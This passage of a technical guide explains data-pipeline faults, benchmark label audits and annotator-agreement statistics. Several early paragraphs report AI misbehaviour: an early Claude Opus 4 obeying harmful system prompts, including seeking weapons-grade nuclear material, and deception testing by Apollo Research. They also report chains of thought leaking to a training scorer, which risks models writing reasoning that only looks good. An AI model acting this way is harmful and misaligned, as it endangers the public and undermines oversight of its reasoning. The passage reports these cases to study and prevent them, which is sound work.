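Text for training language models goes through more processing than a typical spreadsheet, and the faults are similar. A program that extracts text from a two-column page may read across both columns and splice unrelated sentences together. A search for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe misses refusals typed with a curly one. If one set of multiple-choice questions numbers its options from 0 and another from 1, merging them can shift every answer key in one set by a place. A duplicated identifier can match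 one label to several examples, and an unmatched identifier can drop an example from the dataset.

A language classifier with a low error rate can still produce a dataset that is mostly wrong if the language is rare. Suppose 100 of every million web pages are in a rare language, and a classifier recognises 95 of them. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also assigns 0.1% of the other pages, or about 1,000, to that language. Fewer than 9% of the pages it collects would then be in the right language.

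Filters cause a different problem because the finished file doesn't show what they removed. A rule that removes lines without a full stop will delete navigation menus and adverts, as intended, but also poems, recipes and tables, which causes collection bias. Keeping a random sample of what each filter removes lets a reviewer check whether it deleted text that should have been kept.

Whole datasets can go missing too. Anthropic described such a case in the system card (a published safety report) for its Claude 4 models. Its staff found that early versions of Claude Opus 4 would often obey harmful system prompts (instructions that a developer sets at the start of a conversation). One early version, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, tried to find a supplier of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left the only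 dataset with harmful system prompts out of fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined an early version with this fault and advised against releasing it. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the model's excessive obedience to system prompts. It did not think the missing dataset was the only cause of that obedience, and correcting the behaviour took several kinds of changes to fine-tuning. The final model very rarely behaved this way, and when it did, the user had generally also written a long opening to its reply. It is unknown how much of the problem came from the omission, because finding out would require training the same model with and without the dataset.

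The same system card reports that about 150,000 transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deceptive behaviour had entered Claude Opus 4's pretraining data, the large body of text from which the model first learns language. The transcripts described a fictional situation but lacked the system prompts that explained it was fictional. An early version of the model sometimes wrote as if the fiction were true, referring to a made-up chicken company as a party to its training. Additional training largely removed the behaviour, but Anthropic could no longer rely on its tests related to that research for this model. Anthropic also started putting machine-readable markers in transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from future training data.

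Data pipelines can also pass on information they should withhold. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses cases in which a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, reached the system that scored its behaviour in training. Developers try to keep the two apart because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. In the largest case, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought in training Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, before anyone noticed. An earlier error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then to prevent a recurrence.

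### Checks to run on every pipeline

Three inexpensive checks would have exposed most of these processing failures.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Count the records before and after each step | The lost COVID-19 cases; the omitted fine-tuning dataset | Converted gene names; transcripts without system prompts |
| Save and reopen a file, then compare it with the original | Converted gene names; files cut off at the row limit | Wrong labels; the omitted dataset |
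| Trace a random sample of records to their source | Abstraction errors; transcripts without system prompts | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

**Counting records.** Records should be counted in the units that matter, which in the COVID-19 example were cases, not rows. Someone also has to write down the expected count for each source beforehand, because a small missing dataset is hard to notice in a total of several million training examples but easy to see as a zero in a list of planned datasets. Filters and merges are supposed to change the count, so each needs an expected range. The pipeline should stop when a count falls outside its range, because people can overlook a warning in a log.

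**Round-trip tests** need to use the same software as the real pipeline. A script that writes gene names to a text file and reads them back will not detect that Excel converts some of them to dates when someone opens the file. The test data should include names that look like dates, codes with leading zeros, minus signs and accented letters, as well as a file longer than the format allows.

**Tracing samples.** Samples are worth tracing in both directions. Tracing from the finished file back to the source reveals wrong values, but not records that never arrived. To find those, a reviewer has to start with the source, for example by picking laboratory results at random and looking for them in the published figures. If one in five is missing, a sample of 14 has a better than 95% chance of including at least one missing result. For training pipelines, the sample should come from the exact input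 that the model or scoring system receives. Reading a few dozen of the scorer's inputs would probably have revealed the exposed chains of thought, since about 8% were affected.

Finding an error takes a larger sample when errors are rarer. If a share *p* of values is wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a sample of *n* values contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*, which is 45 values at the pooled error rate for record abstraction and about 2,140 at the rate for double entry. If 3% of values were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty, so an error-free sample of that size is weak evidence that the file is clean.

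## Auditing a dataset for wrong labels

Counting records and tracing them to their source will not reveal a label that was already wrong at the source. To find those, someone has to compare labels with a reference standard, the best available determination of the true value. Checking every label this way is usually too expensive, so auditors use software to pick out suspects and ask people to review some of them. A complete audit has five steps:

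1. Define what counts as an error.
2. Flag suspect items.
3. Review a random sample of the flagged items and a random sample of the rest.
4. Estimate the error rate of the whole dataset from both samples.
5. Repair or remove the bad items.

Several well-known audits of AI benchmarks reviewed only flagged items, which makes their error rates hard to interpret.

### Defining an error

RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". Its builders never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write some before they could call any label wrong. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". In an initial review, they made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so Larson and Leach assigned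 them to "budget". Assigning them to "invoice" would have produced a different error rate.

They also recorded why each label failed. A page was "wrong" if a different category fitted it, "unknown" if none of the 16 categories did, and "mixed" if two or more did. Switching to another category corrects the label only for "wrong" pages.

In a coding benchmark, software tests serve as the label. An error occurs when the tests reject a correct solution or accept an incomplete one. Auditors need to decide in advance whether to count both kinds, because methods that start from models' failures tend to find only the tests that are too strict.

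### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, looks for labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts.

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the rest. Rotate the parts until every item has predicted probabilities from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. For each category, take the items that carry its label and average the probability that the classifier gives to that category. This average is the category's threshold.
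3. For each item, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable. If it differs from the item's label, count the item as a likely error.
4. Rescale the counts so that they match the number of items with each label, and read off the estimated share of errors.

Suppose the threshold for "memo" is 0.80. If the classifier gives a page labelled "letter" a 0.85 probability of being a memo, the label counts as a likely error. At a probability of 0.60 it does not, even though "memo" is still the classifier's best guess. Each category has its own threshold because a classifier may be more confident about some categories than others.

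Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller made the method well known in 2021, when they applied it to ten widely used test sets. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. Crowd workers reviewed the flagged items and confirmed about half as errors. The figure is a minimum because it excludes errors the method did not flag.

Confident learning assumes that most labels are right and that the errors do not follow a pattern the classifier can learn. RVL-CDIP violates the second assumption. Of the pages that Larson and Leach moved out of "letter", 84% were memos, and a classifier trained on many memos labelled "letter" learns to classify such memos as letters. When they ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven classifiers, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, depending on the classifier, while human review found wrong or uncertain labels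 on 11.8% of the pages. Between 40% and 57% of the flags were correct, but they caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad labels.

The most accurate of the eleven classifiers gave the lowest estimate, 2.0%, evidently because it had also learned the labelling mistakes better. A low estimate from confident learning can therefore mean that a dataset has few errors or that its errors are consistent.

### Item response theory

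Psychologists who design exams use item response theory to describe how the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability. If the best students do worse on a question than the weakest, the answer key is probably wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied this idea to the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks.

They used a curve with four parameters. For a model with ability θ, the probability of matching the key is

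*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and *a* sets how steep it is there. The floor *c* is the probability for very weak models, which is about 0.25 if they guess among four options. The ceiling *d* is the probability for very strong models. A sound question has a ceiling near 1, even if it is hard. If the key is wrong, strong models converge on the true answer, so the ceiling falls towards 0.

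Land and Bikel turned this into a forced-ceiling test:

1. Estimate each model's ability from items on which better models clearly do better. They used 16,300 items for this, so that bad keys would not distort the scale.
2. Keep the abilities fixed and fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* forced to 1 and once with *d* forced to 0. Each fit chooses its own *a*, *b* and *c*.
3. Compute Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the models' answers.
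4. Flag the item if Δℓ is positive, and review the highest values first.

For a four-option question with *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.25 and a ceiling of 1, a weak model (θ = −2) matches the key 26% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) 99% of the time. With a ceiling of 0, these rates fall to 25% and less than 1%. The weak model's rate is nearly the same under both ceilings, so the test needs strong models.

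The fitting procedure can settle on a poor solution when it estimates *d* directly, though that would seem simpler. One mislabelled item had an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which would have placed it low on the list of suspects, but the forced-ceiling test flagged it.

The test flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Of the 200 with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled, excluding items with no single best answer. If such items count as faulty, 81% of all flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items. The test therefore caught about 710 faulty items and missed about 550, or roughly four in ten.

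A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. An auditor who has only a table of right and wrong answers could reasonably start with it. The forced-ceiling test also depends on a large panel of models. Its precision among the top 100 items was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

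These precision figures have a significant weakness because Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4, rather than people, decide which of the roughly 20,000 items were faulty, based on the judgements of several strong models. Both the test and the standard for judging it therefore depend on strong models' judgements. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel made almost no difference, but that does not rule out mistakes common to all strong models. If weak models guess at random and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the curve looks the same as it would if the answer key were wrong. Land and Bikel therefore treat the flagged items as a list for review, not as corrections.

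The test also needs some variation in the answers. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these were easy, but on a few, every model contradicted the key. Auditors should review such items separately.

### Review by several models

A language model can also check labels directly. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can compute medical scores from patient notes. The benchmark's builders had extracted facts from the notes with GPT-4 and used scripts to turn those facts into scores. The audit covered the 1,047 test labels in three phases.

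In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each label five times, with access to the web and to the original working. The auditors flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) that the model objected to in at least four reviews. One extracted value for albumin, a blood protein, was physically impossible and may have been the patient's haemoglobin.

In the second phase, five new runs of the same model computed each score from the notes without seeing the original label. Hiding the label guards against the excessive trust in suggested labels that Beck and colleagues found among human checkers. The model could also answer that the notes lacked enough information. The auditors generally accepted a result if at least four runs agreed, which gave them 887 labels. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 indicated that the score could not be computed. These 286 labels make up 27.3%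 of the test set.

In the third phase, physicians worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the recomputed labels in 37 cases (74%) and the original labels in 10 (20%).

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the test labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute. This estimate is plausible, but the true share could be lower, because physicians sided with the original label in a fifth of the most disputed cases. The count may also miss some errors, because the five runs did not reach agreement on 160 items and physicians did not review the roughly 600 items on which the old and new labels agreed.

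When several judges audit a dataset, the voting rule determines which errors they miss. *Jais 3* (2026), the Jais Team's report on a family of Arabic language models, used three AI judges to check 15 sets of benchmark questions. The team removed only the questions that all three judges considered flawed, 5.3% of the total. One of the faulty answer keys gave the number of NATO members as 15 instead of 32. Requiring unanimity means fewer good questions are removed, but if each judge independently caught 80% of the bad ones, all three would agree on only about half of them.

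### Partial verification bias

In studies of diagnostic tests, checking only suspected cases causes what medical researchers call partial verification bias. Suppose researchers want to measure how well a scan detects cancer, with biopsy as the reference standard. Doctors seldom perform a biopsy on someone with a clear scan. If the researchers count only patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the cancers that the scan missed, so its sensitivity looks too high. They also leave out most of the healthy people with clear scans, so its specificity looks too low.

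Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates the disease rate separately among people with positive and negative scans, then weights each rate by that group's share of all patients. The correction assumes that biopsy results are missing at random (MAR), meaning that among people with the same scan result, whether someone gets a biopsy does not depend on whether they have the disease. Doctors may break this assumption by choosing patients with worrying symptoms, but a dataset auditor can guarantee it by drawing items at random from each group.

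An audit of SWE-bench Verified lacked that second group. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The auditors judged 59.4% of these tasks (about 82) faulty. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

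The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The auditors chose tasks that o3 often failed, and because faulty tests cause failures, this made faulty tasks more likely to be included. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is at least that high because the auditors did not review the other 362. If 5% of those were also faulty, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

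The other 362 tasks may have a different kind of fault. When tests are too lenient, a model passes with an incomplete solution, so the task looks like one that o3 can solve. If OpenAI had reviewed a random 60 of the 362 and found them all sound, it could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the unreviewed tasks were faulty.

### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items and a flagging method selects 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 200 of the flagged items and 300 of the others, all chosen at random.

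| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Wrong among those reviewed | 120 (60%) | 6 (2%) | 126 |
| Estimated wrong in the dataset | 600 | 180 | **780 (7.8%)** |

Each group's error rate counts in proportion to the group's share of the dataset:

estimated error rate = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078, or 7.8%.

Dividing the errors found by the items reviewed would give 126/500, or 25%, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately checked many suspect items. Counting only the flagged errors would give 6%, which is too low.

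The standard error combines the uncertainty from both samples:

√(0.1² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300) ≈ 0.008.

The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.2% to 9.4%. A simple random sample of 500 items would have had a standard error of about 1.2 points. Without flagging, it would take around 1,100 reviews to reduce the standard error to 0.8 points.

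Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the six errors among the unflagged items, because each stands for 30 errors in the dataset. Reviewers' mistakes also matter most here. If they wrongly rejected 1% of correct labels, about three of the six would be false alarms, and the estimate would fall to about 6.9%. It is therefore worth having a second person check every error found in the unflagged sample, without seeing the first verdict.

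Based on the two samples, flagging caught an estimated 600 of 780 errors, a sensitivity of 77%. An auditor who reviewed only flagged items could not have known about the other 180.

### What the main audits found

| Benchmark | What people reviewed | Faults found | Implication for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | About 82 | At least 16% faulty |
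| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | 249 | About 34% faulty, plus any faults in the other tasks |
| MedCalc-Bench | 50 of 1,047 labels, chosen from the most disputed | 40 labels differed from the physician's answer | No estimate from physicians alone; about 27% according to model review |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions | 1,143 revised, 689 left uncertain | No single error rate |
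| RVL-CDIP | All 400,000 pages | About 42,000 wrong labels | 10.5% wrong |

After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews classed 249 as broken.

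The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. The benchmark's faults may therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

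Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had outside experts judge the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Leading models also attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final judgment and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and the in-house experts settled on a final version for 1,143 of them.

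For some of the 1,143 revised questions, only the worked solution changed, which doesn't affect scoring, so fewer than 46% of the answer keys were found to be wrong. Another 689 questions remain uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the expertise or an agreed source to settle them. Zhai and colleagues published these with a note on the type of specialist needed, which seems better than forcing a verdict.

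RVL-CDIP had the most thorough review. Seven student volunteers examined all 400,000 pages over about two years. The project lead rechecked every label the students rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they accepted. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, so an overall rate is a poor estimate of the rate in any one category.

A much smaller audit had already come within a percentage point of the full review's error rate. Larson and Leach had reviewed a random 1,000 training pages from each category, 16,000 in all, and found 8.1% wrong, not counting pages that fitted several categories. The full review found 9.0% of training pages wrong by the same measure. The difference is larger than chance would explain, and Larson and Leach suspect that some errors become apparent only after a reviewer has seen many similar pages.

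### Errors inherited from other datasets

Developers often build a new benchmark from an older one and carry over its wrong labels. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks contained errors from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions). One wrong answer can spread to many generated versions of the same question. An auditor who finds a wrong label should therefore look for the original, correct it there and search for other copies.

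In some benchmarks, an error in one step of a test can carry over to later steps. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. One of them, OpenExempt, asks how much of a bankrupt person's property is safe from creditors, and gives the model the results of earlier steps. Some of those results were too low because a program had applied each exemption only once. In an adapted version with 69 cases, Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 got 50 right with the original steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with no steps. Two other models' scores changed by at most two cases between the original and corrected steps.

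A program can produce the expected output and still contain errors. In another benchmark, a reference program for a tax case counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer. The two errors cancelled out, so the final answer passed.

Xiao and Cai also searched for identical inputs with different labels, a check that needs neither a model nor an expert. They found 60 groups of such inputs in the 11,545 test records of PolicyGuardBench. Any set of answers that treats identical inputs the same way would contradict at least 61 of the labels. The check doesn't show which labels are wrong, and it misses a mistake that is repeated in every copy of an input. Most of their other findings came from cases they had selected for close reading, so Xiao and Cai rightly do not estimate an overall error rate from them.

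### Repairing or removing bad items

Repairing an item is better than removing it when the existing question has a clear correct answer. Developers can then rescore the models' existing answers. If the repair changes the question, developers have to run the models on it again. When patient notes lacked the necessary information, Ye and colleagues kept them and changed the correct answer to "not available".

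Removing items can introduce collection bias, especially when most of the bad items are of one type. In RVL-CDIP, removing every bad page would take out nearly a third of the letters but hardly any résumés. A benchmark's maintainers should report how many items they removed from each category and give scores on both the original and the cleaned dataset.

Repairing only the flagged items leaves the other errors in place. In the worked example, about 180 of the 10,000 labels would still be wrong. Finding them would take about 50 reviews per error, compared with fewer than two per error among the flagged items. If items are flagged because models disagree with the key, the remaining errors will tend to be wrong labels that models agree with. Repairs then tend to raise the models' scores, while errors that inflate those scores stay uncorrected.

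### Whether corrections change rankings

On HLE, corrections raised the scores of seven models by about 8 to 12 points and separated two models that had tied, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 to 11.8 points. On just the items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Some corrections changed the question, so part of these differences may come from the new wording rather than the corrected answers.

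Xiao and Cai isolated the effect of corrections by rescoring the same answers. In a tax benchmark, the program that produced the answer key had left out a rule that a certain amount cannot fall below zero. Fixing it changed 27 of the key's 300 answers and cut Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 correct answers to four, but the order of the three models tested stayed the same. In another tax test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Fixing this and a related fault raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 correct answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the model that had been first came last. The differences between the models are too small for either order to show reliably which is best.

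Model rankings are most likely to be wrong when some of the models have learned the label errors. On RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach corrected 1,166 test labels and removed the other bad pages. LayoutLMv3, one of the two most accurate models on the original labels, had given the old, wrong label on 76% of the corrected pages. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.6%, while a much simpler linear classifier rose from 93.1% to 94.8% and overtook it. When Larson and Leach instead removed all the bad pages and corrected none, LayoutLMv3 stayed ahead, at 97.2% to 96.8%, because the test no longer included the pages on which it would have been marked wrong for repeating the old errors.

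Known bad items are therefore worth keeping in a separate file, because a model that matches their wrong keys unusually often may have trained on the benchmark. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the apparently wrong keys in preference tests, while similar models matched 38%. They could not inspect its training data, so they treat this as grounds for investigation, not proof. OpenAI became similarly suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors had considered almost impossible.

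### When reviewers share the errors of the models they test

Repeating a review removes random mistakes but not systematic ones. If each of five reviews had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least four would be wrong together on about one item in 2,000. If the model behind all five misapplies a rule that affects 10% of items, all five will be wrong on those items, and the vote will be unanimous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their audit, since every review came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 50 most disputed cases, the answers its reviews agreed on differed from the physicians' 26% of the time.

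Mistakes shared by the reviewing model and the tested model also bias the scores. Suppose both misread the same medical formula. The reviewer will replace correct labels with the tested model's wrong answer and leave any label that already contains the mistake. The tested model's score rises, and a model that reads the formula correctly loses points. Using reviewers from several developers helps somewhat, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

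Measuring this problem requires a reference standard that does not depend on models. Auditors should have experts label a random sample of items without seeing any model's answer, and the sample should include items on which all the models agree with the key. If experts reject 2% of the labels that all the models agreed with, auditors can weight that rate as in the worked example to add the hidden errors to the total. Experts can also check a random sample of proposed corrections before anyone applies the rest. Testers can then score each model on the expert-labelled items. A model that scores much better on labels corrected by AI reviewers than on expert labels may be benefiting from mistakes it shares with those reviewers.

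## Estimating the true label when annotators disagree

To show that a label is wrong, an auditor needs a more reliable reference to compare it with, and often none exists. Nobody can look up whether a comment is toxic, and for many medical images the only evidence is several doctors' written opinions. Statistical models can estimate the true label and each annotator's error rate from the conflicting labels alone, provided that the annotators make their mistakes independently and that each item has one true label.

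### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, but it looks too good when one label is common. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 comments:

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: toxic** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: not toxic** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments. Yet two people who each marked 10 comments as toxic at random would agree on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

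κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

If half the comments had been toxic and the annotators had still disagreed on ten, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered or numerical labels, where a near miss can count as a smaller disagreement. In the example, alpha is about 0.45.

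Klaus Krippendorff treated agreement coefficients of 0.8 or more as strong. *SPOT* (2025), a dataset of French online comments, just reaches that level. On 500 comments, the annotators' raw agreement was 91%, and kappa and alpha were both about 0.80. Researchers often quote a scale on which a kappa above 0.61 is "substantial", but its inventors offered no evidence for the cut-offs.

### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

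Suppose two annotators are each right 85% of the time on a balanced yes/no task and make their errors independently. They agree on 74.5% of items, which gives a kappa of only 0.49, yet a majority vote of five such annotators would be right 97% of the time. Two annotators who follow the same mistaken rule can have a kappa of 1 and be wrong on every item the rule affects.

In a classroom example from *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), annotators watching for engagement may agree closely and all overlook students who are engaged but quiet. A model trained on their labels will overlook those students too. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) points out that oversimplified instructions can also produce high agreement, and recommends reporting agreement together with evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an external reference.

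The choice of annotators can determine whether a model grader appears to agree with people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one grader with two panels of people who had rated the same summaries. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The grader's scores matched one panel's well but were uncorrelated with the other's. The comparison covers a single dataset and does not show which panel was right, but a tester with only one panel would have had no sign that the other would give a different result.

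### The Dawid-Skene model

Most methods for combining conflicting labels build on a method developed for a medical problem. Clinicians may report the same facts about a patient differently, and often nobody knows the correct answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Researchers later applied the method to labels from crowd workers, and now also use it for labels from models.

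Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the model in modern notation. Each item *i* has a true category, and category *k* has frequency π*ₖ*. Each annotator *j* has an error matrix θ*ⱼ*, whose entry θ*ⱼₖₗ* is the probability that the annotator answers *l* when the truth is *k*. For a yes/no task, the matrix contains the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true labels, usually each item's share of votes, and alternates between two steps:

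1. **Estimate the error rates.** Treat the current probabilities of the true labels as if they were counts. If an item has a 70% chance of being a yes, it counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. Compute each annotator's error matrix and the frequency of each category from these counts.
2. **Estimate the labels.** Use the error rates to recompute the probability of each category for every item: *pᵢ*(*k*) ∝ π*ₖ* × ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼₖₗ*, where *l* is the label that annotator *j* gave to item *i*.

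The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities in step 2 is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's mistake does not change the probability that another will make the same one.

Suppose yes and no are equally common, and an annotator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 says yes to an item while two annotators with values of 0.60 say no. The yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each no vote multiplies them by 0.40/0.60 = 2/3. The odds of yes are therefore 19 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 8.4 to 1, a probability of about 0.89, although the majority said no. If only 10% of items were truly yes, the same votes would give a probability of 0.48, so the result also depends on the estimated frequency of each category.

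### How disagreement reveals error rates

Even without the true labels, we can work out which annotators are accurate from how often they agree with one another. Call the expert among the three annotators above A and the others B and C. If their errors are independent, A agrees with B and with C on 59% of items each, while B and C agree with each other on only 52%. The likeliest explanation for why B and C each agree more with A than with each other is that A is usually right.

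When the two categories are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the calculation is short. Let *c* be twice the agreement rate minus one, so that *c* is 0.18 for A with B, 0.18 for A with C, and 0.04 for B with C. If *a* is A's accuracy, independence implies that

(2*a* − 1)² = *c*AB × *c*AC / *c*BC = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81,

so *a* = 0.95. (The equation also allows 0.05, and analysts rule that out by assuming that annotators do better than chance.)

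With only two annotators, estimating the model requires information beyond their labels. In a yes/no task, those labels provide three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the frequency of yes. Three annotators provide seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to labels from two language models, using 400 labels assigned by people as a starting point. Its results probably depend heavily on those 400 labels and on its built-in assumption that the language models are usually right.

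A small trusted set is useful even with more annotators. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of video clips with sound, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each crowd worker's mistakes on that subset to set the starting estimate of their error rates. When an annotator has given few labels, the original procedure often estimates an error rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is implausible and lets a single vote overrule everyone else. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting with a weak assumption about each annotator, equivalent to having seen about eight earlier labels, 60% of them correct.

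### When annotators share mistakes

Suppose B and C are still right only 60% of the time but now agree on 95% of items, because they learned the task from the same faulty guide. With this new agreement rate, the formula gives an accuracy of 59% for A and 97% each for B and C. On the item above, the model's probability of yes would be about 0.1%. Someone who knew how B and C's errors were related would put it at 93%. Labeling more items would not help, because the agreement rates in this example are already exact.

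Medical researchers use the same kind of model, which they call a latent class model, to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that two tests may fail on the same patients because they measure the same substance in the blood, or because every test does worse on mild cases. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors are independent biased the estimated sensitivity and specificity. The estimates were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as if it were always right, so the method can be worth using even when the assumption is false.

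Item difficulty is one common cause of shared mistakes. In 2009 Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added it to the model and called the result GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). For a yes/no task, the probability that a labeller with ability α correctly labels an item with easiness β is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A labeller with ability α = 2 is right 98% of the time on an easy item (β = 2) and 55% of the time on a hard one (β = 0.1). A labeller with ability 0 is guessing. One with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps from misreading the instructions, and GLAD can then reverse their votes. GLAD is a form of item response theory in which the correct answers are unknown.

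Crowd workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which is difficult even for experts. GLAD's combined labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs and a majority vote matched on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

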